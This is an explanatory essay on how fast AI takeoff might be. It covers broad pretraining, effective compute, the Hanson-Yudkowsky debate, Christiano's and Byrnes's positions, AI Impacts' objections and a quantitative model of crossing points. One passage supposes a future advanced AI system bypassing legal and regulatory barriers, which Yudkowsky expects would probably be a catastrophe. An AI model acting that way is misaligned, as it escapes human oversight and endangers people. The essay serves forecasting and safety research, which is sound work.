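# Broad pretraining, simultaneous gains across fields, and the speed of AI takeoff

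## What the takeoff dispute is about and what pretraining does

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to being able to do nearly all cognitive work, and then to doing it better than people. Researchers disagree about how long this will take and whether it will include a sudden break with earlier progress.

Much of the disagreement comes from how developers now build AI. A chess program of the 1990s could only play chess, but the systems behind today's chatbots go through one broad training process that improves them at many kinds of work at once. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, leading systems pass licensing exams in law and medicine, write working software from simple prompts, and answer PhD-level science questions as well as specialists do. Three years earlier, leading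 systems could do none of this reliably. Some people infer that AI will reach human level in most fields at nearly the same time, making the transition abrupt. Others agree that the gains are broad but expect a drawn-out transition, because some fields are harder than others and slow progress in those fields holds back the rest.

The speed of takeoff matters for anyone trying to prepare. Tom Davidson, who studied the question for the funder Open Philanthropy, lists several reasons in the full *Takeoff speeds report*. A faster takeoff leaves less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return, and less time for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. It also gives the technology less time to spread, which makes it more likely that one company or government gains a decisive lead.

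### One objective, many skills

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of its training, in which developers feed it billions or trillions of examples of text and other data. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) likens the procedure to autocomplete. The network takes in a text one word at a time and assigns probabilities to the possible next words. The training algorithm then adjusts the connection strengths slightly so that the actual next word will get a higher probability in similar contexts. Training reduces the loss, a single number that measures how far off the predictions are. A large run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

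Models pick up skills such as law and arithmetic from the training text, since that objective doesn't specify any of them. In *Some intuitions about large language models*, Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, gives toy examples of what a model would need in order to finish various sentences. A sentence that stops just before the name of Denmark's capital requires geography, and one that stops after "3 + 8 + 4 =" requires addition. A film review that begins by saying the writer laughed throughout requires some grasp of sentiment, and a line giving the Spanish for "pretty" requires translation. The same objective exercises all of these skills because the training text contains all of them.

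Tasks that share a training objective can still improve at different rates. Wei treats the overall loss as a weighted average over a vast number of such tasks, and an average can fall while its parts change very differently. If the loss drops from 4 to 3 and the model's grammar was already perfect, the improvement came from somewhere else, perhaps from mathematics. A shared objective therefore doesn't settle the takeoff question by itself.

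Pretraining produces a base model, which developers then refine in post-training to shape it for particular tasks and behaviour. One common method is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward sometimes reflects human preferences, but in mathematics and programming it can come from an automatic check that the answer is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that from January 2025 onward, gains came increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer at the time of use, whereas earlier gains had come largely from bigger pretraining runs. The newer methods helped most in mathematics, coding and science. This is a problem for an argument that starts from the breadth of pretraining. If progress depends increasingly on answers that a machine can check, fields with such answers could pull ahead of the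 others even though every field shares the same base model.

### Counting compute

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one basic arithmetic step. The totals are so large that people usually compare them by orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so four are a factor of 10,000.

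Raw compute is a poor guide to capability over time, because better algorithms get more out of each operation. Effective compute corrects for this. In the version of Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, it is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software, so that one FLOP spent with 2025 methods might be worth ten spent with 2020 methods. For the largest training run, the full expression is

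effective compute = software × (FLOP per dollar) × (dollars spent on FLOP)

Effective compute is the product of the three factors, so their growth rates add. In an invented example, if spending rises tenfold, the chip cost per operation halves, and algorithms become five times as efficient, then effective compute rises a hundredfold. That is two orders of magnitude, although spending rose by only one.

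OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 show why the correction matters. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), so the two are close in effective compute despite the large gap in raw compute. How fast algorithms improve in general is much less certain. The same paper looks for models that matched earlier ones using less compute, and finds yearly savings from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. It calls this method quite unreliable.

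A deeper problem is that a better algorithm may not be better by the same factor at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) represents this with a function, f(C). If an old algorithm reaches some level of performance with compute C, the new one reaches it with C/f(C). When f is the same for every C, one multiplier describes the improvement and effective compute is well defined. When f grows with C, the multiplier depends on the size of the run, and algorithmic progress can appear to speed up merely because runs are getting bigger. Davidson's framework also doesn't treat data and training environments as separate inputs. Effective compute is still the most convenient measure available for comparing fields, but it is only approximate.

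### Ways of measuring a takeoff

The research group AI Impacts uses "discontinuity" to mean a single advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the size of such a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.) In one record of computer chess ratings, the group finds a jump in 2007 worth slightly more than five years. These estimates require some judgement about how to extend the old trend. The group also excludes the first appearance of a thing, such as the first scooter of a given brand, because going from zero to one is an infinite jump by this measure but is of no interest.

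The *Takeoff speeds report* quotes an economic test proposed by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would feel frantic to live through. Davidson restates the test as a ratio between successive doubling times. If output took 24 years to double, then eight, then two, then one, the ratios would be three, four and two. Davidson labels ratios of four or more fast and ratios of two or less slow. Between 1100 and 1913, a period that includes the industrial revolution, the ratios were between two and three.

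Economic output is an imperfect measure of what AI can do. Building houses takes materials and machinery no matter how much thinking is available, and Davidson's report suggests that going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might raise world output by much less than a factor of two. Economic effects could also appear long after dangerous capabilities do. Davidson therefore focuses on the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them.

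In that definition, a cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the brain does, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts but turning the wrench doesn't. Each task is weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary adjustments and could make them within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means there must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of every person doing the task. Davidson concedes that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. At 5%, one isolated success such as driving could count as the start, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. With world output near $100 trillion and about half of it going to labour, automating a fifth of the work would be worth around $10 trillion a year. The share would be hard to measure in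 practice, and the tasks that make up an economy keep changing.

Christiano's test and Davidson's measure capture different things. The *Takeoff speeds report* separates capability takeoff, the speed at which AI's abilities improve, from impact takeoff, the speed at which its effects on the world grow. A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but regulation or caution could keep very capable systems out of the economy for decades. Effects can also grow faster than abilities if businesses adopt advanced systems with less delay than they adopted earlier ones. Davidson's 20%-to-100% interval concerns capability, because it depends on what AI could do if organisations chose to use it.

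### Sudden, fast and slow

People often confuse "fast takeoff" with "discontinuous takeoff". A fast takeoff lasts about a year or less. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* defines a continuous takeoff as one that stays "roughly in line" with an extrapolation of past progress, with no single project getting far ahead of all earlier ones. A takeoff can be both fast and continuous if the existing trend is steep enough. Davidson argues in a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, that takeoff could take under a year without any break in the trend. The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the side of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps in height but is still too steep to ski down safely. A slow takeoff can also include a discontinuity, since a jump worth ten years of progress on a slow trend might still leave decades of work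 to do.

The older habit of calling smooth takeoff "slow" adds to the confusion. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that under smooth progress, useful AI is available early to help build better AI, so the whole process may finish sooner. According to Davidson's report, for a given difficulty of building AGI, a faster takeoff means AGI arrives later, because the weaker systems before it did less to speed up the research.

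In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) separates two hypotheses that writers on AI risk had tended to conflate. "Sudden emergence" is a jump to AGI from a world of mostly inconsequential systems. "Explosive aftermath" is a rapid climb from AGI to something far more capable. Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described sudden emergence in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). In his description, narrow tools accumulate without changing the world much, and then, over a month or perhaps a day, one system appears that is about as able as a person along most dimensions. He calls this the "brain in a box" scenario, a phrase from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. Someone can doubt that scenario and still expect an explosive aftermath,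 for instance because AGI could speed up AI research. The argument from broad pretraining bears mainly on emergence, since it concerns how AI reaches human level across many fields. Davidson's interval also covers the period leading up to AGI and ends there, whereas the interval that the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses in the book *Superintelligence* begins at AGI.

### What counts as human level

In Garfinkel's alternative to the brain in a box, AI takes over a few more tasks each year. Eventually some system can do everything a person can, but by then AI has long surpassed people at most of it. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which may be far better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough for all conditions. "Human-level AI" is therefore unhelpful as a name for a single moment, and it makes more sense to ask when AI reaches human level in a particular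 field.

Even then, the comparison depends on which human is chosen. In the interview with Lempel, Garfinkel mentions the year AI first beat the best player at chess and the year it first beat a typical person at recognising certain images, which are very different standards. Davidson uses a human professional. Suppose the average adult scores 40 on an exam, a working professional 70 and the best specialist 95, and AI gains ten points with each order of magnitude of effective compute. AI would pass the professional three orders of magnitude after the average adult, and would need another two and a half to catch the specialist. Comparing AI with champions in one field and ordinary people in another can therefore make the gap between the fields look larger or smaller than it is.

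The choice of test also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems do better on standard tests than in real use, and calls their abilities "jagged" because they can master difficult exams but still fail at some basic tasks. An AI that passes a bar exam may still be unable to run a case.

Once the baseline and the test are fixed, a field's crossing point is the level of effective compute, or the date, at which AI matches that baseline. The distance between the earliest and latest crossing points is their spread. If the spread were one order of magnitude and effective compute grew by one order of magnitude a year, all fields would cross within about a year of each other, even on a smooth trend. A spread of six orders of magnitude would take six years at the same pace. The remaining questions are whether most fields cross close together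 and, if they do, whether the change is abrupt, both in what AI can do and in its effects on the world.

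## The argument that one general system reaches human level everywhere at once

The case for an abrupt transition has several steps, and many people accept some of them while rejecting others. In order, they are:

1. One training process improves AI at every kind of cognitive work.
2. The skills rise together because they draw on shared underlying abilities.
3. The range from a weak human performer to an excellent one is narrow compared with the whole range that AI crosses.
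4. Most fields therefore reach human level within a narrow band of effective compute.
5. AI passes through that band quickly, so the change is abrupt.

The argument needs step 2 because skills that share a training process can still improve at different rates. It also needs the human range to be narrow. If experts stood far above novices on the scale of AI progress, AI could take many years to get from novice to expert level, even if all its skills improved at the same rate. And even if the human range covers only a narrow band of compute, the change is abrupt only if developers cross that band quickly.

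The step from 3 to 4 also depends on an unstated assumption that human level is about equally hard for AI to reach in every field. Without it, AI could reach human level in different fields at very different times, even if the human range is narrow in each one. For example, people find it easier to follow a conversation in a noisy room than to multiply eight-digit numbers, but machines passed people at multiplication many decades before they could follow a conversation.

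None of the main participants in this debate defends all five steps for language models. Almost everyone accepts that one process trains many skills. Eliezer Yudkowsky defends shared abilities, a narrow human range and an abrupt change, but he had in mind a deeper kind of generality than language models showed when he wrote. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that intelligence has much of a shared core. Paul Christiano expects very general AI, but thinks it will move through the human range gradually and that weaker versions will already have changed the world. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends a shared core and an abrupt change, but for a kind of AI not yet built.

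### Thousands of tools or one mechanism

The dispute over a shared core goes back to an exchange of blog posts in late 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very rapidly.) Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. It develops tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge one day productive enough to dominate most industries.

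The nearest real attempt Hanson found was by the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build this kind of self-improving tool set. In 1968 his team demonstrated a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team understood before almost anyone else what computers were good for, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without having become radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough, because most tools also depend on "thousands of small insights" that build up across a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky attributed the failure to weak feedback, arguing that Engelbart's tools did little to make the team better at inventing tools, whereas human brains produced ideas that made people better at producing ideas.

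If Hanson is right, engineers have to assemble the abilities needed for law, medicine and accounting more or less piece by piece, and the fields reach human level one after another. If instead one mechanism provides most of the ability in every field, improving it improves performance in all of them. Hanson applies the piecemeal view even to insects. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he suggests that an insect's intelligence lies largely in doing many small things robustly in a complicated environment, so reproducing only its core functions would miss most of what it can do.

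By 2011 the disagreement had narrowed to how much a single future insight into the architecture of thinking could add. Hanson called this the question of how "chunky" the insights are in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), which he wrote after the two met for a live debate. Part of Yudkowsky's evidence for large chunks was that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, as though one underlying factor were at work. Hanson replied that the correlation has other possible causes. Clever people may tend to marry each other, tasks may support one another, or some brains may have a better supply of a chemical that all mental work uses.

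Elsewhere Hanson gives a simpler explanation. Most tasks use many mental modules, and any two tasks will share some of them. Suppose two tasks each depend on six modules and share four, and the modules count equally and vary independently from person to person. Scores on the two tasks will then have a correlation of 4/6, or about 0.67, even though no general ability exists. Improving one module would improve performance on only the tasks that use it. So skills that rise and fall together across people, or across AI models, need not all come from one mechanism.

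Hanson drew his evidence largely from the history of innovation, where most of the value comes from many small improvements, and from AI itself. Yudkowsky admired the architecture of Doug Lenat's program Eurisko, but Lenat had concluded from it that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, since the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. Hanson expected the breadth of future superintelligences to come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources" and little from general architecture.

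Language models fit neither picture neatly. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) counted a Go program that taught itself with a single neural network as evidence against Hanson. Hanson answered that one capable system built around one simple tool is weak evidence about broad intelligence. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later extended Yudkowsky's argument to GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2020, where a simple off-the-shelf design with a lot of compute beat many specialised programs. Yudkowsky has since said that reality went further in his direction than he had expected, because general systems needed so little architectural complexity.

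Language models still partly support Hanson's view. Their architecture is simple, but their knowledge comes from an enormous body of human writing, and their progress has depended heavily on computing power. If a model's skill in a field depends on how much people have written about it, or on how easily a machine can check the answers, then models with the same simple architecture can reach human level in different fields at quite different times. Language models also led Yudkowsky to soften his older position. Since they improve quickly without redesigning themselves, he finds it more plausible that AI could stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence.

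### What chimpanzees and humans might show

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a shared core is biological. *Surprised by Brains*, from the 2008 debate, describes two imaginary observers who have never seen intelligence and are wondering what the first humans will do. The sceptic argues that chimpanzees share 95% of these hominids' genome, so chimpanzees should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The believer answers that returns on brain complexity may be discontinuous. Learning might compound during childhood, or a single missing part might make the difference between walking and flying. Yudkowsky agreed with a reader who objected that this was only a surface analogy. He had meant it to counter the feeling that a sudden, enormous change is too absurd to consider, and it left open how probable such a change is.

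Yudkowsky made the inference more explicit in September 2021, in a section-by-section reply to an essay Christiano had published in 2018. He argued that natural selection changes a species by adding a modest number of genes, and that whatever it added to chimpanzee-like ancestors had to be useful in their way of life. Their descendants can now do nuclear engineering, chemistry and metallurgy, none of which any ancestor practised. Evolution selected brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, and those brains turned out to work for the other fields too, without a separate ability evolving for each. A small change in design can therefore produce ability in many fields together. As Yudkowsky put it, "There are in fact ways to eat whole swaths of domains at once."

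If the inference is sound, it establishes that such designs exist. It doesn't settle whether AI developers will come upon one suddenly, or whether language models are already an example. In 2021 Yudkowsky's answer about language models was mostly no. He described GPT-3's generality as "weirdly shallow". In his view, it could handle a wide variety of problems by memorising many shallow, overlapping patterns, but it wasn't as deeply general as a chimpanzee and didn't reach far beyond the fields that had huge datasets. He did think that many abilities seemed to emerge together between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Still, anyone who cites the breadth of language models as proof of his thesis is relying on evidence he treated as a partial case at best. His judgment was about GPT-3, though, and the models that now pass professional exams are far more capable.

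In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander tries to use the analogy with human evolution to estimate how long a takeoff would last. Animals have been evolving since the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago, and the step from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans took about seven million years, or 1.4% of that time. AI research began in the mid-1950s, so 1.4% of its history is roughly one year. Alexander rightly calls this comparison forced, since nothing ties the pace of AI research to the pace of evolution. It does show why the analogy makes people think of fast takeoffs, because even a transition with seven million years of intermediate steps looks sudden next to the hundreds of millions of years before it.

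### Christiano's reply and Yudkowsky's answer

Christiano concedes that the comparison between chimpanzees and humans is awkward for his view. A human's brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. If evolution had been trying to produce good scientists all along, this would suggest that tripling the size of an AI and adjusting it slightly could make it radically more powerful.

His reply begins with the point that evolution selected only weakly for the ability to do science or accumulate culture. Chimpanzees survive and reproduce without science and with little culture. When one animal passes on what it knows, the benefit goes largely to the group, while selection acts mostly on individuals. A process can make steady progress on the trait it selects for while other traits stay undeveloped, and a neglected trait can then improve rapidly once it starts to matter. Alexander compares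 this to a company that keeps improving its products but has never had a sales department. When it opens one, sales leap, although the company's underlying ability has hardly changed.

AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness. If general reasoning makes a system much more useful, they will want it as early as possible, even in a slow or expensive form. The first general systems should therefore be weak and then improve gradually. Christiano adds that a slightly worse version of a transformative technology is usually still very valuable, so the world will be changing fast well before the strongest systems appear. Alexander reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three.

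Yudkowsky grants in reply that a process aiming at generality would probably follow a somewhat different path from evolution's, but he doesn't accept that this makes smooth progress the default again. Evolution's indifference to science explains why chimpanzees aren't scientists, but it doesn't remove the evidence that a small change of design can open up many fields. Christiano's gradual transition requires a kind of AI that is general enough to double the world economy in four years but not general enough to go much further, and that arrives years before anything stronger. Yudkowsky says such a technology is possible but sees no reason to expect it.

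Yudkowsky also argues that similar designs can have very different effects. A system with 19 of the 20 insights needed for a great result doesn't necessarily achieve 95% of that result. His example is the nuclear pile, an early form of reactor, in which each splitting atom causes some average number of further splittings. If that number is 0.999, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its starting size after 10,000 rounds. If it is 1.001, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could cross a similar threshold. Christiano agrees that this feedback exists but expects it to build up visibly. In his view, AI will at some point double the speed of AI research, another doubling will take perhaps six months, the next three, and so on.

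Yudkowsky doubts that weaker systems would be allowed to do much, even if they could. A flawless translation program wouldn't remove the legal barriers to trade and migration, and a new vaccine design would still need regulatory approval. He expects world output to keep growing at around 5% a year until an advanced system bypasses these obstacles, which he thinks would probably be a catastrophe. He therefore forecasts a slow impact takeoff followed by a very sudden one, and smooth economic growth would not be evidence against this. The forecast is hard to test because it predicts little that could be observed beforehand.

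The strength of the chimpanzee argument depends partly on why culture took off in humans. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time. On average, the skill fails on about the tenth copying. At 95% accuracy it lasts until about the twentieth, so a small gain in accuracy doubles how long the skill lasts, and that duration grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. This would produce something like a threshold even if evolution had been trying to build cultural animals from the start, which would weaken Christiano's reply. But some skills take less accuracy to pass on than others, as catching fish does compared with building a house. If each skill becomes sustainable at a different level of accuracy, the number of sustainable skills can rise smoothly even though each one appears suddenly. Sharp gains by AI on single tasks are likewise compatible with a gradual spread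 across fields.

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson argues that humans pulled ahead because language let them accumulate insights, which requires no great advance in brain architecture, and that chimpanzees had no way to copy the improvement. If he is right, the human jump is weaker evidence about how AI will develop. Language models learn from accumulated human writing during pretraining, so they have already had much of the benefit that chimpanzees lacked. Competing AI companies can also imitate one another. But imitation mainly affects whether one project gets far ahead of the rest, and a whole industry could still cross human level in many fields together.

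Christiano's reply also depends on developers noticing the improvements that evolution ignored, which they haven't always done. The field largely dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. If researchers overlook a simple idea while computing power keeps growing, they may have much more hardware to use when someone finally tries it, making the eventual jump bigger. Steady growth in compute keeps progress smooth between discoveries where compute and insight can replace each other, but where an idea mainly helps researchers use more compute, discovering it late has a larger effect than discovering it early would have had.

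Alexander concluded that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight in either direction. That seems right about timing, since both sides can explain the same history. The comparison is better evidence that one design can serve many fields than evidence of how quickly developers will get from a poor version of that design to a good one.

### How narrow the human range is

Yudkowsky has long argued that people misjudge the scale of intelligence because they compare humans with one another. On his scale, the village idiot and Einstein are almost side by side, with the chimpanzee and the mouse far below them and a lot of room above. An AI moving up this scale would seem dim for a long time and then quickly pass all of humanity.

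Alexander illustrates the idea with an AI whose "effective IQ" starts at 0.1 and triples each year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. The growth rate is the same in both years, but the second tripling covers nearly the whole human range. If the range from weak to excellent performers spanned four triplings instead, the same AI would take four years to cross it and would spend several years better than beginners but worse than experts. Real IQ scores can't show which version is closer to the truth, because they rank people against each other and have no meaningful zero from which to measure a tripling.

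Christiano expects AI to "move slowly through the human range on many tasks". He pictures AI in any one field becoming gradually more useful, matching human output at some point, and then taking something like a year to double its impact. He reasons that progress at that point should be about as fast as it was just before, unless investment is also growing much faster. Human level is not a special threshold for a machine, so one would need some reason to expect progress to speed up there.

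That argument is a reason to doubt that AI will jump at human level, but it doesn't establish how wide the human range is. If the range is narrow, AI improving at a constant rate will still cross it quickly. The width can also differ between fields. In one profession the best practitioners may be a little better than the average, while in mathematics a few people prove theorems that most mathematicians could not prove in a lifetime. It is therefore safer to treat step 3 as a separate claim for each field and baseline than as a single fact about human minds.

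### AI Impacts' objections

AI Impacts reviewed the main arguments for a discontinuity and found none of them convincing, though it considers the question open. Several of these arguments closely match steps in the argument from generality. AI Impacts assesses each one starting from the observation that large technological discontinuities are rare.

The group's "one algorithm" entry is the closest to the idea of a shared core. If intelligence is conceptually simple, researchers might find it in one or a few steps, each of which would be huge progress. Evolution's relatively quick discovery of human intelligence and the success of deep learning are reasons to suspect this. But people have invented many simple things without causing discontinuities. To accept the argument, the group would want evidence that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and that very simple inventions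 tend to cause discontinuities.

The entry also distinguishes two cases, and the distinction matters more now than it did when AI Impacts drew up the list in 2018. If the key algorithm is still missing, its discovery could bring a jump. If developers already have it, they mostly need enough hardware, which would ordinarily lead to continuous progress. Anyone who argues from the success of pretraining seems committed to the second case. They can still expect a fast takeoff, but because the discovery has already happened, the speed would have to come from steep growth in effective compute and a small spread of crossing points.

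Another argument is that even if technical progress is smooth, its consequences will jump. A boat that improves a little each year will one year be able to reach the next island, and its value will then rise suddenly. AI Impacts replies with an economic argument about these "payoff thresholds". If a gun became a hundred times more valuable once its bullets went just over 500 metres per second, manufacturers whose guns managed only 100 would have reason to spend up to nearly a hundred times the old cost to reach 500. Bullet speed might leap when they succeeded, but value for money would not, since the better gun would cost so much more. Nuclear weapons may be a real example, as they were a discontinuity in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

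This answer is strongest when developers can see the threshold and aim at it, which pretraining makes somewhat harder. A company that pays for a larger training run can expect lower prediction error and a generally better model, but it often can't predict which tasks the model will start to do well, so it can't raise its spending in advance to smooth out those gains. The economic argument still applies to the model as a whole, since investors expect general improvement to be worth a great deal and have been spending accordingly.

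The "human-competition threshold" is a more specific version of the argument. Even if nothing in nature makes human level special, humans do most of the valuable mental work, so an AI system that goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better could suddenly become more valuable. AI Impacts replies that people vary in skill, which makes "competing with humans" a long series of small thresholds, and that the gap between human and machine differs by task. It would reconsider if evidence showed that people differ very little in some mental ability that matters almost everywhere, which is almost exactly steps 2 and 3 combined. The disagreement is therefore about measurable facts, and AI Impacts is making a judgment about what they will turn out to be.

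The last relevant entry starts from the unevenness of AI's skills. By the time a system can replace a person at a job, it will already be far better than people at most parts of it, so performance on those parts would jump on the day of replacement. AI Impacts notes that this should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, yet discontinuities are rare. People usually adopt a new technology piecemeal, as drivers did when they began using computers to navigate while still steering themselves. But some advantages can't be adopted separately. If a computer reacts very fast but can't drive safely, a human driver can't make use of its fast reactions.

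Uneven skills mean that AI reaches human level on separate tasks at different times, but they can also cause it to reach human level in several whole jobs at once. Suppose AI can already do most of the work of lawyers, accountants and engineers, but fails in each job because it loses track of projects that last more than a few days. One improvement in keeping track of long projects would then bring it to human level in all three professions together, even if they had little else in common and the other skills they require had matured at different times. If each profession requires a different missing skill, AI will reach human level in them at different times, however general the underlying model is.

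### Abruptness from a different kind of AI

In 2025 Steven Byrnes made a very strong form of the claim about shared abilities, arguing for something close to the "brain in a box" scenario without basing it on language models. Byrnes thinks the human brain, especially the cortex, runs on a fairly simple core learning method that researchers have not yet reproduced. Eight billion people share basically one brain design, and any of them can set out to learn industrial design. An AI built on the same principle could do the same without developers preparing data and training exercises for each profession.

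Byrnes estimates that once such a system does anything that looks impressive and seems to be on the way to general intelligence, reaching superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research. Ten people could do 30 person-years of research in three years. Language models became useful early because they imitate what people write. Byrnes argues that a system that has to work things out for itself gets no such early benefit, so most of the work comes before anyone outside the project has reason to notice it. Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when they could have appeared years before, but cites Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases as exceptions.

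If Byrnes is right, most of the usual evidence about takeoff speed is poor evidence, including simultaneous gains by language models in law, medicine and coding. Smooth progress in those models wouldn't count against a later jump, since the jump would come from another source, and broad progress wouldn't count in favour of one, since Byrnes attributes it to imitation of human text rather than to the mechanism that would cause the jump. This is a minority position, as Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think of language models as being on a continuous path to superintelligence.

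Critics have replied, much as Christiano does, that a new approach would start out inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much computation as a brain to match top experts. Developers would combine this early version with language models, so its gains would blend into existing trends. The critics also argue that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick results. The essentials of a modern language model can be explained in about 30 pages, yet it took years of research to make the models as good as they are. And since evolution proceeds by small steps that each have to be useful, the brain's method presumably has useful partial versions.

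Byrnes responds that the partial versions won't do anything language models can't already do, so nobody will be impressed by them, and that adding imitation to the new method would hinder it more than help. A related point with some force is that people copying a finished design can end up in a different position from whoever developed it step by step. Steam engines improved gradually, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

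But Byrnes's short interval also depends on where it starts. "Impressive" means doing something that language models can't, so as language models improve, a new kind of AI has to be stronger to meet that standard. That leaves less distance to superintelligence, even if the new research goes no faster. The interval would also begin after language models had changed the world and machines had taken over much of the work that people do today, so an abrupt advance in capability could follow a long, gradual change in the economy.

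## How abrupt the change is when compute grows smoothly

Even if compute grows smoothly, AI could go from doing a little of the world's cognitive work to doing nearly all of it within months, without a new kind of AI like the one Byrnes describes. How long this takes depends on how much more effective compute AI needs to do nearly all of the work than to do a little of it, and on how fast effective compute grows.

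### Spread and growth

Imagine a list of every cognitive task, with a crossing point for each one in orders of magnitude of effective compute. Suppose these crossing points follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s, so that about two thirds of them lie within s of the mean. Suppose also that effective compute starts at level c, in the same units, and grows by g orders of magnitude a year. After t years, the share of tasks AI can do is

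share = Φ((c + gt − m) / s)

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. The share reaches 10% when effective compute is 1.28 standard deviations below m, and 90% when it is 1.28 above. Those two points are 2.56s apart, so

years from 10% to 90% = 2.56s / g

If compute grows fivefold a year, g is about 0.7. The transition then takes about four months if s is 0.1, but about seven years if s is 2.

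| Standard deviation of crossing points (orders of magnitude) | Fivefold growth a year | Tenfold | Hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 1 | 3.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 2 | 7.3 years | 5.1 years | 2.6 years |

Whether a spread is narrow or wide therefore depends on how fast compute grows. At fivefold growth, a standard deviation of one order of magnitude produces a transition of nearly four years, even though it seems small next to the five and a half orders of magnitude between the training compute of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and that of the largest run of 2022. At hundredfold growth, the same spread produces a transition of 1.3 years, the same length that a spread about a third as wide would produce at fivefold growth.

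The length of the transition also depends on the chosen start and end points, because the last tasks on a bell curve are far from the middle. With s at 1 and compute growing fivefold a year, going from 90% to 99% of tasks takes a year and a half, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes about another year. Real crossing points may not follow a bell curve. If a few tasks are much harder than the rest, most fields could cross quickly, but those few could still take a decade.

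### Why a release can look like a jump

Effective compute may grow smoothly across the industry, but users see it grow in steps, when a company releases a model trained with much more effective compute than its last one. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that effective compute grew by about 2.5 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-3, based on roughly 100 times the computation and an assumed threefold gain from better algorithms.

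Suppose a step of that size were centered on the middle of the bell curve. If s were 0.5, the share of tasks AI could do would go from under 1% to over 99% with a single release. If s were 1, it would go from 11% to 89%, and if s were 2, from 27% to 73%. More frequent releases would make each jump smaller. If compute grew fivefold a year and a company released a model every six months, each step would be 0.35 orders of magnitude. With s at 1, no release would then add more than about 14 percentage points, but with s at 0.1, a single release could still take AI from 4% of tasks to 96%.

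The timing of a release also affects how abrupt the change looks. With s at 1, a step of 2.5 orders of magnitude that ended exactly at the mean would take AI from under 1% of tasks to 50%, and the next step would take it to over 99%. People would see two leaps instead of one, although the underlying trend was the same.

When compute grows fivefold a year, a step of 2.5 orders of magnitude takes more than three and a half years to build up, so leaps like these follow a long wait and don't mean that progress has sped up. The steps mainly reduce how much warning people outside the company get. Developers can test smaller or partly trained models along the way, which gives them a better chance of seeing the rise before others do.

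### Davidson's 2023 estimate

Davidson's model uses the same two quantities, but runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks ("20%-AI") to AI that could readily automate all of them ("100%-AI"). The effective FLOP gap is Davidson's term for the difference in the effective compute needed to train the two. The best guess is four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000), although Davidson considers anything from one to eight plausible. If tasks followed a bell curve, a gap of four orders of magnitude between 20% and 99% of them would correspond to a standard deviation of about 1.3 orders of magnitude.

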